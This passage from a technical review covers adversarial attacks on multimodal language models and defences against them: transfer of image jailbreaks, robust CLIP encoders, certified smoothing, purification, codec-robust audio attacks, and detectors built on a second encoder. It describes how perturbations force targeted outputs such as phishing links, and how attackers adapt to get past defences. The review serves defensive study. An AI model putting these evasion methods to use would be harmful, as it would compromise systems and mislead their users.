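Some earlier results fit the inference. Zhao, Pang and colleagues found that matching a sentence's vector transferred worse than matching a picture's, although matching the sentence's appeared to work better on the surrogate. In audio, Chen and colleagues computed sounds through a complete model, and these worked less well on a model with the same encoder and a different language model. But the sounds kept most of their success, so attacks computed through a language model can sometimes transfer.

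The jailbreak studies differ from the perception studies in other ways that could explain the gap. One image had to work for many requests, whereas most attacks on perception compute a new change for each picture. The image also had to overcome safety training, which doesn't protect a model against describing the wrong object. Gupta and colleagues say they don't know which differences matter most. *FORCE* (Lin, Paren and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation: image jailbreaks depend on such narrow features of one model that even tiny changes to its weights can stop them working.

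A direct test would compare two sets of pictures, made with the same surrogates and pixel limit and tried on the same victims. The first set would be made to match the representation of a target picture. The second would be made, using the surrogate's language model, to elicit a harmless sentence that no ordinary picture evokes. Each picture would have to work for only one question, and both sets would be scored equally strictly. If the inference is right, the first set should transfer much better. Repeating the comparison with pictures that must work for many questions would show how much that requirement contributes to the failure to transfer.

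Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) came close to running the second half of this test in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*. With full access to LLaVA, they altered photographs so that the model produced captions unrelated to the scene, including a rude refusal to answer. These attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time, but they tested transfer only for untargeted attacks.

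The same mathematics rules out randomly permuting a model's weights as a defence here, though Gupta and colleagues suggest it might block attacks on the model's representations. Suppose a developer rotates the output of a public encoder and adjusts the projector to undo the rotation. A vector computed for the old coordinates would no longer work if inserted directly, but an altered picture would work as well as before, because the system would still give the same answer to every picture.

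### Does transfer follow the encoder?

In June 2026, Malik and colleagues reported that transfer depends largely on the encoder, not the language model. They built four versions of LLaVA with the same language model but different encoders. One used the ordinary CLIP encoder, and the others used FARE, AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G, which were trained to be harder to attack. The researchers computed untargeted attacks through each complete model and tried the altered pictures on the other three. The table gives caption scores for attacks that change each pixel by up to 8 steps out of 255.

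| Attack computed on | Score with CLIP | FARE | AdvXL-H | AdvXL-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 126.5 | 117.9 | 108.4 | 110.4 |
| CLIP | 2.0 | 114.1 | 108.4 | 109.8 |
| FARE | 44.9 | 19.1 | 105.3 | 104.6 |
| AdvXL-H | 111.8 | 96.6 | 44.1 | 95.1 |
| AdvXL-G | 113.8 | 100.2 | 93.1 | 46.6 |

The attack computed on the CLIP model reduced that model's score almost to zero but lowered the other three models' scores by at most about 3%. On VQAv2, which consists of questions about pictures, the same kind of attack lowered the CLIP model's accuracy from 75.7% to 32.8% and the others' by less than one percentage point. Sharing a language model was not enough for the attacks to transfer, even though the researchers had computed them through it.

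The table supports the rest of Malik and colleagues' account less well. They describe strong transfer within families of encoders, with CLIP and FARE in one family and the two AdvXL encoders in another. But the attack computed on AdvXL-H lowered AdvXL-G's score by 14% and FARE's by 18%, so it did slightly more damage to FARE, which is outside its family.

Within the CLIP family, transfer depended on the direction. Pictures computed on FARE lowered the CLIP model's score by 64%, while pictures computed on CLIP lowered FARE's by only 3%. FARE's further training probably taught it to ignore fragile details that CLIP still relies on. Attacks computed on CLIP could then fail on FARE because they exploit those details, while attacks that work on FARE would need changes that affect both encoders. Because three of the four encoders had such training, the experiment can't fully separate the effect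 of using a different encoder from the effect of using a more robust one.

Two results with ordinary encoders also suggest that the encoder matters. When Zhang, Bai and colleagues attacked LLaVA-1.5 using different surrogates, the best surrogate was a CLIP encoder of the same type as LLaVA-1.5's own. VEAttack, computed using only CLIP's encoder, did nearly the same damage to three models that combine this encoder with different language models. Malik and colleagues did not make this comparison in their June 2026 transfer tests, which all used the same language model.

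Neither experiment isolates the effect of the projector. In the four versions of LLaVA, each encoder came with its own trained projector, so either part could have stopped the attack. Gupta and colleagues attribute the failed jailbreaks to the projector, but VEAttack worked even though the models connected the encoder to the language model in different ways. An untargeted attack may damage the encoder's output so much that no projector can recover the image's content, while a jailbreak needs a precise effect that a different projector may destroy.

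Targeted attacks on perception probably fall between these two cases. In *InstructTA*, success rates differed widely between three models with the same encoder. The encoder determines which vectors an attacker can produce, but the projector and language model affect how often the answer matches the target.

### Evidence against the explanation

Gupta and colleagues cite several studies in which altered images transferred between vision-language models. One is *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Black-Box Vision-Language Models*, by Hu, Yu and colleagues (2025). Gupta and colleagues describe its attacks, like those of Zhao, Pang and colleagues, as aimed at particular outputs but not universal. Other studies they cite changed the visible meaning of an image or sought harmful output in general without trying to make the model follow any instruction.

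These results contradict the broad claim that image attacks do not transfer between vision-language models, but they don't refute a narrower claim about universal jailbreaks. The study by Hu and colleagues could support the idea that attacks transfer by changing what the model sees, if its own attacks worked that way. It would count against that idea if the attacks produced outputs that no target picture would produce. The difference between targeted and universal attacks does not settle this, because an attack can be targeted without imitating another picture.

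The explanation is also hard to refute in its present form. Under it, attacks on representations don't transfer unless the models' representations are aligned or some other condition holds. Because the required degree of alignment and the other conditions are unspecified, almost any result could fit. Gupta and colleagues concede that their similarity measures are heuristic and may be insufficient to predict transfer. A stronger test would be to measure similarity between many pairs of models, use it to predict which attacks will transfer, and then check the predictions on new pairs.

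The explanation for ordinary vision-language models relies on the projector, so it doesn't cover the results on Chameleon, which has no projector. Gupta and colleagues suspect that Chameleon's versions represent images too differently for jailbreaks to transfer between them, but didn't measure this.

They also cite research suggesting that models' representations become more alike as the models grow, which could make transfer easier in future. The effect would depend on the kind of similarity. Two encoders might come to arrange pictures in the same way but still use different coordinates. An altered picture that matched its target on one encoder would then also match on the other, but a fixed vector computed for one would fail on the other. Encoder-only attacks could therefore become easier to transfer even if representation attacks did not. The commercial tests show no steady trend so far,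 with success against newer models rising for Anthropic and falling for OpenAI.

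## Experiments on making the encoder robust

Adversarial images computed on ordinary CLIP had almost no effect on the FARE and AdvXL encoders. This is an easy test for a defence, because a determined attacker would compute the perturbation on the robust encoder itself. In most of the experiments below, the attacker can do this.

### Training against an attack

Adversarial training, the method behind these encoders, alternates between two steps. An attack such as projected gradient descent first looks for the most harmful change to a training picture within the perturbation budget. The training procedure then adjusts the encoder's weights to reduce the harm. With $L$ for the harm and $\delta_i$ for the change to picture $x_i$, the goal is

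$$\min_{E} \; \sum_i \; \max_{\delta_i} \; L\big(E,\, x_i + \delta_i\big) \quad \text{with every pixel of } \delta_i \text{ between } -\epsilon \text{ and } \epsilon.$$

The attack has to start again after every adjustment to the encoder's weights, because a change to a picture that worked against the old weights may not work against the new ones. If the attack takes ten steps per picture, each adjustment needs about eleven passes through the encoder instead of one.

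This training does not guarantee robustness, because the attack used in training may miss the most harmful change, and the loss does not cover changes larger than the training budget.

### TeCoA and FARE

The two best-known methods for making CLIP robust date from 2022 and 2024 and now serve mainly as baselines for newer ones. The first, TeCoA, by Chengzhi Mao and colleagues, treats CLIP as a classifier that assigns a picture to the label whose text vector is most similar to the picture's vector. According to *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), TeCoA keeps the text encoder fixed and trains the image encoder so that an altered picture still matches its own label better than the others.

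*Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) points out two problems with using an encoder trained with TeCoA in a vision-language model. TeCoA trains only on ImageNet labels, so it may distort details that those labels don't depend on. Its loss also uses cosine similarity, which ignores vector length, so training can change the length of the vectors, and this may affect the language model.

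Their own method, FARE, uses neither labels nor text. It keeps an unchanged copy of the original encoder, $E_0$, and trains the new encoder $E$ to reproduce the original's output even when the picture has been attacked:

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(x) = \max_{\delta} \; \|E(x+\delta) - E_0(x)\|_2^2.$$

The language model can keep working when its encoder is swapped because this loss keeps the vectors that the projector and language model receive close to the ones they were trained on. A change of zero is always within the budget, so the loss for a picture is at least $\|E(x) - E_0(x)\|^2$. If the loss is 4, the new encoder's output for the clean picture is at most 2 away from the old encoder's output for it. The new encoder's output for any attacked version is also at most 2 away from that old output, so the attack can move the new encoder's output by at most 4.

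Schlarmann and colleagues ran FARE for two passes over ImageNet, using about 0.2% of the compute needed to train CLIP. They then put the new encoders into LLaVA-1.5-7B without retraining the rest of the model. The table gives caption scores on COCO and accuracy on VQAv2, before and after attacks that change each pixel by up to 4 steps out of 255.

| Encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
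|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2 steps | 98.4 | 30.3 | 66.9 | 21.8 |
| FARE, trained at 2 steps | 109.9 | 31.0 | 71.7 | 23.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4 steps | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2 | 31.7 |
| FARE, trained at 4 steps | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3 | 30.5 |

FARE outperforms TeCoA mainly on clean pictures. Neither is robust in the everyday sense, since an attack with the same perturbation limit used in FARE's training still removes 60% of its caption score. The test was fair in that the attacks had full access to the model under test.

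The targeted results look much better. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA write six exact strings, such as a phishing link or advice to sell stocks, on 25 pictures each. With ordinary CLIP they succeeded every time, even at the smaller budget of 2 steps. With the encoders trained at 4 steps, they failed in all 150 attempts at each budget, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%. They used 10,000 iterations per picture and warn that the attack is much less successful with 500, so testing with too few iterations can make a weak defence look strong.

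They conclude that hidden attacks by third parties "are no longer possible" once the encoder is replaced. That claim is too broad because it rests on attacks with a budget of 4 steps, while most attacks on commercial models use 16. The tested attacks also aimed for an exact string, which is a harder goal than the general content of a target picture.

Research on robust CLIP encoders still often uses small budgets. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025), which compares a newer training method with TeCoA and FARE, trains at 1 or 2 steps.

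### Robust encoders trained on web-scale data

FARE's two aims can conflict, because an encoder can't copy CLIP exactly and also ignore small changes to which CLIP is sensitive. Suppose two photographs differ by 8 steps at every pixel, and the original encoder places them 10 apart. The picture halfway between them is within 4 steps of both, but whatever the new weights are, its representation must be at least 5 from one of the two original representations. The loss is the squared distance, so it is at least 25 for at least one of the photographs.

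Malik and colleagues argue that this need to stay close to CLIP limits how robust such encoders can become. In their June 2026 study, they instead took encoders that others had trained adversarially and trained a new projector and language model to use the encoders' output. They followed LLaVA's usual two stages, training the projector first and then the projector and language model together. They call this end-to-end training, although the encoder stays fixed by default.

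The encoders differed mainly in their training data. A medium-sized one, ViT-B/16, had adversarial training on ImageNet alone. The AdvXLCLIP encoders had adversarial training on captioned web pictures, and the AdvXL encoders had the same kind of training followed by more on ImageNet. The table gives averages over two captioning tests and four question-answering tests. "Strong" is an attack that tries several reference answers, then repeats the attack with more precise arithmetic on the pictures where it failed.

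| Encoder | Captions: clean | 4 steps | 8 steps | 8, strong | Questions: clean | 4 steps | 8 steps | 8, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 9.6 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 54.6 | 14.0 | 12.5 | 0.0 |
| FARE, trained at 4 steps | 87.6 | 55.0 | 39.0 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 30.9 | 25.9 | 14.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 54.3 | 36.6 | 20.3 | 7.3 | 36.6 | 26.1 | 19.1 | 10.1 |
| AdvXL-G | 85.7 | 73.6 | 56.3 | 34.4 | 45.8 | 35.2 | 27.6 | 22.4 |
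| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 81.5 | 64.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 43.0 | 32.5 | 25.9 |

AdvXLCLIP-L, which is the same size as CLIP's encoder, beats FARE in every column. Under the strong attack, it leads by 28 points on captions and 12 on questions, but its caption score still falls by more than half and its accuracy on questions falls by half.

The thoroughness of the attack matters as much as the budget. FARE's caption score at 8 steps is 39 under the single attack and 13 under the strong one, so testing with only the single attack would overstate the score threefold.

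It's harder to say why AdvXLCLIP-L is better. Unlike FARE, it learned from captions and did not have to resemble CLIP, and it had far more training data. The new projector and language model can't be the whole explanation, because ViT-B/16 had them too and did worse than FARE. Malik and colleagues credit adversarial training on captioned pictures, citing AdvXLCLIP-L's lead over the AdvXL encoders. But the AdvXL encoders also had that training, followed by further training on ImageNet, so the comparison is better evidence that the ImageNet training did harm.

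The study also proposes a way to choose an encoder before building a whole model around it. It fits a linear map from the robust encoder's vectors to CLIP's, then tests how well the mapped vectors classify attacked pictures. The AdvXL encoders did much better on this test than encoders trained only on ImageNet, and later did better inside LLaVA. Only one of the ImageNet-trained encoders was also tested in LLaVA, so there is little evidence on how well the test predicts results there.

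#### Training the language model on attacked pictures

Malik and colleagues also tried adversarial training on the rest of the system. During LLaVA's second training stage, they attacked each picture through the complete model and trained the projector and language model to answer correctly anyway. With ordinary CLIP, this lowered the clean caption score from 100.3 to 54.8 and left the score under the strong attack near zero. If the encoder's output for an attacked picture no longer reflects the picture, the language model has little to learn from.

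With AdvXLCLIP-L, the same training raised scores under the strong attack from 41.6 to 43.5 on captions and from 25.9 to 30.2 on questions. The paper reports that the clean caption score fell four points, from 96.1 to 92.1. But the separate scores it lists for this configuration, 112.8 on COCO and 64.8 on Flickr30k, average 88.8, a drop of seven points. That loss is hard to justify for a gain of two points on captions under attack. The result on questions is easier to justify, since the score under attack rose 4.3 points and the clean score fell 2.5. Training the encoder at the same time lowered the caption score under the strong attack to 35.1.

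#### Targeted attacks

For targeted attacks, Malik and colleagues used three target captions on 25 pictures each, again with 10,000 iterations. Almost all attacks on ordinary CLIP succeeded. FARE was partially robust at a budget of 4 steps, but most attacks on it succeeded at 8. The models built on AdvXLCLIP-L suppressed the attacks at both budgets and still wrote good captions.

FARE only partly resisted the attacks at 4 steps, although it had resisted every attack in the tests by Schlarmann and colleagues. Malik and colleagues retrained FARE for pictures 336 pixels wide instead of 224, which gives an attacker 2.25 times as many pixels to change. The target captions also differed. Either difference could explain the gap, so a developer can't safely assume that a published result holds at another resolution.

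All these attacks computed gradients through the complete defended model, so they were adaptive. The largest budget, 8 steps, is half the budget in most tests on commercial models. The targets were again captions, so the experiment does not directly measure how well AdvXLCLIP-L would resist an attack that imitates another picture's representation.

### The cost on ordinary pictures

Robust encoders lose more accuracy on some tasks than on others, which average scores don't show. In tests by Malik and colleagues, FARE matched ordinary CLIP on VizWiz, a set of questions blind people asked about their own photographs. But on TextVQA, which requires reading text in the picture, FARE scored 31.0% and CLIP 42.9%.

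Schlarmann and colleagues found a similar pattern in classification. With FARE trained at 4 steps, accuracy fell only from 99.3% to 96.0% on STL-10, whose ten broad categories include "ship" and "dog". It fell from 79.2% to 58.1% on types of flower, from 77.9% to 63.8% on car models, and from 62.6% to 18.3% on satellite images. Telling two flowers apart can depend on fine texture, and adversarial training may make an encoder less sensitive to it. The drop on satellite images probably has another cause, since FARE was trained only on the everyday photographs in ImageNet.

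Results from the newer encoders suggest that narrow training data causes much of the performance loss. AdvXL-G, whose final round of training was on ImageNet, scored 22.6% on TextVQA. The smaller AdvXLCLIP-L, trained without that round, scored 39.0% and was also more robust. The larger AdvXLCLIP-H reached 42.3%, and its clean caption average of 100.0 is practically the same as ordinary CLIP's. Its size may have helped, so robustness could still lower scores when encoders of equal size are compared.

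Models with robust encoders also make more mistakes about which objects a picture contains. On POPE, the test with yes-or-no questions about objects, LLaVA's F1 score was 86.4 with CLIP, 77.1 with FARE and 83.4 with AdvXLCLIP-L. F1 combines the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right with the share of the objects present that it confirms. Someone choosing an encoder for a system that reads labels or identifies products should test that task directly, because an average captioning score might not show the loss.

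### Averaging over noisy copies

Adversarial training only makes the known attacks harder. Feature-space smoothing, by Xia and colleagues, averages the encoder's output over many noisy copies of a picture and has a proven minimum similarity between the attacked and clean representations. This minimum depends on the noise strength $\sigma$, the Euclidean length $\epsilon$ of the attacker's change, and a score $S$ for how well the representation survives the noise alone.

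The proof depends on how much two clouds of noise overlap. Noisy copies of the clean picture form one cloud, and noisy copies of the attacked picture form another, shifted by at most $\epsilon$. When the shift is small compared with $\sigma$, most points are about equally likely in both clouds. Any score between 0 and 1 that averages $S$ over the first cloud must therefore average at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(S) - \epsilon/\sigma)$ over the second, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The bound holds for every encoder and every attack, including adaptive attacks. Multiplying the bound by 2 and subtracting 1 gives the guaranteed cosine similarity.

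Xia and colleagues count a picture as protected if the guaranteed similarity is above 0.5. Solving the bound for $\epsilon$ gives the largest change for which that holds, the certified radius:

$$R = \sigma\,\big(\Phi^{-1}(S) - \Phi^{-1}(0.75)\big).$$

For $S = 0.95$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the radius is $0.5 \times (1.645 - 0.674)$, or about 0.49.

Ordinary encoders tolerate noise poorly, so Xia and colleagues leave the encoder unchanged but add a small network before it to remove noise and another after it to correct the vectors. At $\sigma = 0.5$, these additions raised CLIP's average certified radius from 0.10 to 0.46. The resulting system protected 94% of pictures against a change of length 0.25, but fewer than 1% against a change of length 0.75.

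#### How much the guarantee covers

These radii are tiny compared with the changes real attacks make. A 224 by 224 pixel picture has 150,528 colour values. If they run from 0 to 1, changing each one by 16 steps out of 255 gives a change of length about 24, roughly 50 times CLIP's average radius. A change of length 0.46, spread evenly over the picture, moves each value by less than a third of one step.

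More noise would not close the gap, because no encoder could recognise anything under the amount required. With $S = 0.95$, a radius of 24 needs a $\sigma$ of about 25, while the whole range from black to white is 1.

Noise also reduces accuracy long before that point. In a test that matches COCO pictures to captions, ordinary CLIP ranked a correct caption first for 56.1% of pictures. With smoothing and no attack, the share of pictures with a certified correct caption was 51.9% at $\sigma = 0.125$ and 26.8% at $\sigma = 0.5$. Allowing a change of length 0.125 reduced these shares to 19.6% and 5.8%.

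The theorem describes an average over infinitely many copies, so an encoder that uses a finite number only approximates the one in the theorem. For the certificates, Xia and colleagues estimated $S$ from 10,000 copies per picture, which leaves little sampling error. For their tests on language models they used eight, which is fast enough for practical use. On a professional graphics card, captioning one picture took 0.53 seconds with one copy, 0.89 with eight and 4.04 with 64. At that rate, 10,000 copies would take more than nine minutes.

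#### What happened under real attacks

Xia and colleagues also attacked the smoothed encoder directly, and the results depended heavily on which attack they used. With a total change of length 8, ordinary projected gradient descent left 80% of CLIP's representations above a similarity of 0.5, while a version that adapts its step size left 5%.

Their classification results under the same kind of attack need more caution. At length 16, fewer than 1% of representations stayed above 0.5, yet 86% of pictures still got the right label, about as many as at length 0.5. The attack only pushed the representation away from its starting point. An attack aimed at the boundary between labels would test the classifier better.

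The experiments on language models used attacks much closer to those in earlier sections. The goal of M-Attack, FOA-Attack and AttackVLM was to make LLaVA-1.5-7B describe a target picture. Each had full access to the protected encoder and could make changes of up to 16 steps. For 100 pictures, the table gives the percentage of captions that still matched the original description and, after the slash, the percentage that matched the target.

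| Encoder | No attack | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | AttackVLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 92 | 1 / 93 | 1 / 94 | 3 / 88 |
| TeCoA | 76 | 51 / 16 | 21 / 37 | 17 / 43 |
| FARE | 85 | 44 / 24 | 19 / 51 | 18 / 44 |
| Smoothed CLIP | 92 | 63 / 3 | 65 / 6 | 71 / 4 |
| Smoothed FARE | 85 | 64 / 10 | 43 / 14 | 52 / 7 |

This is the most relevant test of TeCoA and FARE for encoder-only attacks, because its attack method and budget match those of real attackers. FARE roughly halves FOA-Attack's success rate, and TeCoA reduces it somewhat more. Neither approaches the near-perfect resistance that Schlarmann and colleagues found at 4 steps.

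Smoothing looks far better, but the attacks may not have been properly adaptive. Xia and colleagues ran the attacks in their original configurations, which were not designed for an encoder that adds random noise. An attacker who knows about the noise would average the gradient over many noisy copies before each step. FOA-Attack did much more damage than M-Attack to FARE but no more to smoothed CLIP, possibly because the noise disrupted the optimisation. Malik and colleagues found that a simpler defence, adding noise to the picture without smoothing the encoder, fails against fully adaptive attackers. The 3% to 6% in the table is therefore best read as the success rate of existing attacks, and an adaptive attack might succeed more often.

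A larger budget also weakened the defence. In a classification test with LLaVA, smoothed CLIP kept 87% accuracy under FOA-Attack at 16 steps but 35% at 32 steps. At 32 steps, the attacker obtained the chosen label in 24% of attempts.

### From a stable representation to a stable sentence

None of the results in the last table is certified, even for changes within the theorem's size limit. The certificates cover only the direction of the single vector that summarises the whole picture, while LLaVA takes the patch tokens as input.

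Even for the right vectors, a similarity of 0.5 would leave much room for error. Xia and colleagues work out the consequences for a system whose answer is itself a vector of length 1. Let $a$ be the similarity between the clean answer and the correct one, and $\gamma$ the similarity between the attacked answer and the clean one. The similarity between the attacked answer and the correct one then lies within

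$$\gamma a \pm \sqrt{(1-\gamma^2)(1-a^2)}.$$

With $a = 0.9$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, that range is 0.07 to 0.83. At 0.07, the answer under attack has almost nothing in common with the correct one.

Xia and colleagues have no such formula for sentences, where a small shift that changes "a" to "no" can reverse the meaning of what follows.

The similarity between an encoder's representations of attacked and clean images also does not reliably predict whether the captions stay correct. Under FOA-Attack, this similarity averaged 0.67 for TeCoA and only 0.59 for smoothed CLIP, yet 65% of smoothed CLIP's captions stayed correct, compared with 21% of TeCoA's. TeCoA's lower clean score explains only a small part of this gap. Xia and colleagues suggest that adversarial training shifts the vectors away from those the language model was trained to interpret.

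### Audio encoders

All of these experiments used image encoders. Schlarmann and colleagues note that FARE's loss can apply to any model with an intermediate layer that links two kinds of input, and the output of Whisper's encoder fits that description. Applying the loss to Whisper would mean finding harmful changes to the waveform and training the encoder to limit how far they move its output in each time slice. The training would probably have to include universal perturbations as well.

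A robust image encoder is no evidence that the same training would work for audio, because speech depends on brief, quiet details that the training might suppress. Of the 65 studies on attacks and vulnerabilities in the survey by Jain and colleagues, 9 have audio inputs and 58 involve images or video. These counts exclude defences, so they don't show how much work exists on protecting audio encoders.

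Certified smoothing would face the same difficulty with audio as with images. One second of audio at Whisper's sampling rate has 16,000 samples. The universal perturbations of Ziv and colleagues changed each sample by up to 0.02, so a one-second perturbation has a Euclidean length of up to 2.5. Certifying a radius of 2.5 with $S = 0.95$ would require noise with a $\sigma$ of about 2.6, which is more than 40 times the typical speech level of 0.06.

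## Experiments on checks around the encoder

Many developers can't replace their encoder with a robust one because they buy the complete model from another company, but they can still add checks before and after the encoder. Researchers have studied defences less than attacks. The survey by Jain and colleagues draws on 65 works about attacks and vulnerabilities, and 23 others for its discussion of defences.

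### Changing a picture before encoding

An attack depends on exact pixel values, so a system can try to disrupt it by changing the pixels again before encoding. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tried eight simple treatments on 50 pictures they had altered with VISTA. The table gives the attack's success rate in percent at the loose similarity threshold of 0.3.

| Treatment | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
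| None | 96 | 94 |
| JPEG compression, three quality levels | 90–94 | 90–96 |
| Resizing to 512 or 768 pixels | 90–92 | 94–96 |
| Random (Gaussian) noise | 68 | 68 |
| Median filter | 78 | 64 |
| Pixel averaging | 62 | 56 |

With 50 pictures, chance can move a rate near 94% by about seven percentage points either way, so the test found no clear effect of compression or resizing. The resizing test was also easy for the attack, because VISTA's pictures are 224 pixels wide and resizing them to 512 or 768 pixels enlarges them without discarding anything. Shrinking a large picture might disrupt an attack more.

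Averaging neighbouring pixels worked best, but more than half of the attacks still succeeded. If an attack changes two neighbouring pixels from 100 to 116 and 84, averaging them restores both to 100. If it raises both to 116, averaging leaves them at 116. Averaging therefore removes fine patterns and leaves broad ones. It also blurs the small print on a scanned page.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also uploaded 100 altered pictures by hand to the public websites of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, without knowing how those sites process pictures. They report 92% success. In their main test, the same version of the attack averaged 79% over these three models, so the choice of 100 pictures may have favoured the attack. The result still suggests that the sites' ordinary processing gives little protection.

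Purification is a stronger treatment. Zhao and colleagues tested a version called DiffPure, which adds random noise to the picture and then cleans it with a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by removing noise. The more noise DiffPure adds, the more of the picture the diffusion model redraws. The table gives the success rates of M-Attack-V2, in percent, on three older models.

| Treatment | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 |
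|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 67 | 97 |
| JPEG compression, quality 75 | 97 | 68 | 82 |
| Light purification | 72 | 20 | 56 |
| Heavy purification | 7 | 6 | 8 |

Heavy purification stopped nearly all attacks, but Zhao and colleagues note that at this strength it comes close to generating a new picture. A diffusion model that redraws an invoice may replace a digit with a plausible but wrong one. Neither study reports how well the models describe clean pictures after treatment, so it is unclear how much these defences reduce accuracy on such pictures. The studies also don't report how often treatment restores the correct description of an attacked picture. If an attack succeeds 7% of the time, the model may describe the original scene in the remaining cases, or something else entirely.

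The protection can also weaken when a better attack appears. Against GPT-4o with light purification, the original M-Attack succeeded on 43% of pairs and M-Attack-V2 on 72%, although neither was designed to survive purification. An attacker who knows about the purification can also allow for it when computing the picture, but neither study tested this. Malik and colleagues found that noise alone fails as a defence against fully adaptive attacks.

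### Compressed sound

Most voice products already compress sound before the model receives it. Messaging apps and internet calls often use the Opus format, and streaming services use MP3 or AAC. These formats save space by discarding details that listeners hardly notice, which tend to include small changes to a waveform. Earlier work on speech recognition had proposed compression as a defence, and it stopped the noise that Sadasivan and colleagues played through a loudspeaker.

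Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026), in *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, designed an attack to survive compression and tested it on three open audio models. They counted the attack as successful when the output contained the attacker's text word for word. On Qwen2-Audio, with 50 recordings of routine banking requests, it succeeded in 80% of cases after Opus compression at 64 kilobits per second and in 88% at 128. It succeeded in 74% to 90% of cases after MP3 compression, which it had not been designed for.

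How well AAC compression protected against the attack depended on the model. The attack's success rate on the banking requests was 2% with Qwen2-Audio but 54% to 66% with Qwen2.5-Omni, a newer model from Alibaba. Nobody had adapted the attack to AAC either, so an adapted version may succeed more often against Qwen2-Audio.

Low-rate compression can look like a complete defense if it is tested only against attacks that don't adapt to it. Roh and colleagues computed the same kind of attack without allowing for compression, using music recordings. It succeeded every time on uncompressed sound and never at the three lowest Opus rates. When the attack did allow for compression, it succeeded in up to 60% of cases at those rates.

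The study is limited as evidence about encoder-only attacks because Roh and colleagues used gradients from the complete audio model, and their altered recordings did not transfer between the three models. The changes were also large. In the main comparison on Qwen2-Audio, the original speech had about four times the power of the change. A person might well hear a change that large, but there may be nobody listening on an automated telephone line.

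It remains unknown whether compression stops the universal perturbations of Ziv and colleagues. They add their perturbation to the waveform, where compression could weaken it, but they did not test this. Roh and colleagues incorrectly say that the attack changes the model's internal representations, after any compression has taken place.

### Detecting an altered input

Instead of repairing an input, a system can try to recognise that someone has altered it. One approach is to record what the encoder's output looks like for thousands of ordinary inputs and flag anything unusual. Let $D$ be such a detector, and suppose an altered picture $x'$ matches the target picture $t$ exactly in the encoder $E$. Then

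$$D(E(x')) = D(E(t)).$$

If $t$ is an ordinary photograph of an ambulance, the detector must either pass both pictures or flag both, however it is tuned. Similarly, in audio, a close match to a synthesised phrase looks like someone saying "unlock the door".

In practice, a targeted attack doesn't match the target's representation exactly, and a detector might learn to recognise the remaining error. Untargeted attacks should be easier to detect, since they push the representation away from its starting point without aiming for that of an ordinary input. A detector could therefore score well on untargeted attacks and still miss targeted ones that imitate a real input. An attacker who knows the detector can also try to keep the error within the range it accepts. A useful test would report results for targeted attacks separately and include attacks adapted to the detector.

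Detectors can do better with information that the encoder's output leaves out. Ziv and colleagues pad or trim the target recording to a fixed length, so a short phrase presumably has silence after it in the target representation. If a user speaks for eight seconds and the model transcribes only three words, a simple program that detects speech could reveal the mismatch. This check seems to require little computation, but it is only a suggestion, and an attacker could choose a longer phrase to avoid it.

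Another approach compares the picture with the model's own description of it. MirrorCheck, a detector proposed in 2024, has an image generator draw a picture from the description and then measures how similar the drawing is to the input. For the tank that a model describes as an ambulance, the generator draws an ambulance. The result depends on the encoder that makes the comparison:

- With the attacked encoder, the altered tank already has a representation close to an ambulance's. The drawing matches it, and the attack passes the check.
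- With an encoder that the attack doesn't affect, the altered picture still resembles a tank. The drawing doesn't match, and the check raises an alarm.

Asking the model whether its description is correct has the same weakness as using the attacked encoder, since the model's answer relies on the same false representation. A strict comparison would also flag many accurate descriptions, because image generators make mistakes, as Stable Diffusion did with the giraffes in the *InstructTA* experiments.

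### A second encoder as a cross-check

A system can also run every picture through a second encoder and treat disagreement between the two as a warning. The second encoder should be trained differently, so that a change computed on one is less likely to affect the other. DINOv2, which was trained without captions, is a good second encoder to use with CLIP, because attacks that Zhao and colleagues computed on CLIP encoders transferred poorly to the large version of DINOv2.

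The separation is weaker when pictures are computed on DINOv2 and tested on CLIP, so training encoders differently doesn't guarantee that they have different weaknesses. On one CLIP encoder, pictures computed on the smallest DINOv2 scored 0.39 for closeness to the target, while pictures computed on another CLIP encoder with the same square size scored 0.40. Zhao and colleagues also attacked commercial models using only two DINOv2 encoders as surrogates, and succeeded on 91% of pairs with GPT-4o and 81% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but on 5% with Claude 3.7.

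An attacker can also target both encoders at once. M-Attack-V2 still worked on the GPT-6 models with DINOv2 and a small vision-language model added to its CLIP surrogates. But Zhao and colleagues did not report whether those pictures also fooled DINOv2, as they would need to do to pass a cross-check.

#### How many warnings are false

Even a good cross-check produces mostly false warnings if attacks are rare. In a hypothetical example, a service receives a million pictures a day, 100 of which attackers have altered. The second encoder disagrees on 90% of altered pictures and 1% of ordinary ones. The service then gets 90 correct warnings and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one warning in a hundred is correct.

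Adding a third encoder seems to solve this. The service could warn only when both extra encoders disagree with the main one. If their errors are independent and each has the same error rates as before, both disagree with the main encoder on 81 of the altered pictures and about 100 (0.01%) of the ordinary ones, so almost half of the warnings are real.

The calculation fails if the encoders have trouble with the same pictures, such as blurred, crowded or badly lit ones. Suppose half of the ordinary pictures that make one encoder disagree also make the other disagree. The service then gets about 5,000 false warnings along with the 81 real ones, so fewer than 2% of the warnings are real.

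Shared weaknesses also affect how many attacks get through, so a service should measure how often its encoders all miss the same picture, using pictures computed against all of them. Multiplying the separate miss rates is not enough. Two encoders that each miss 10% of attacks would both miss only 1% if their failures were independent, but an attacker who computes a picture against both is trying to make them fail together. Miss rates measured on simpler attacks give little indication of how often that will work.

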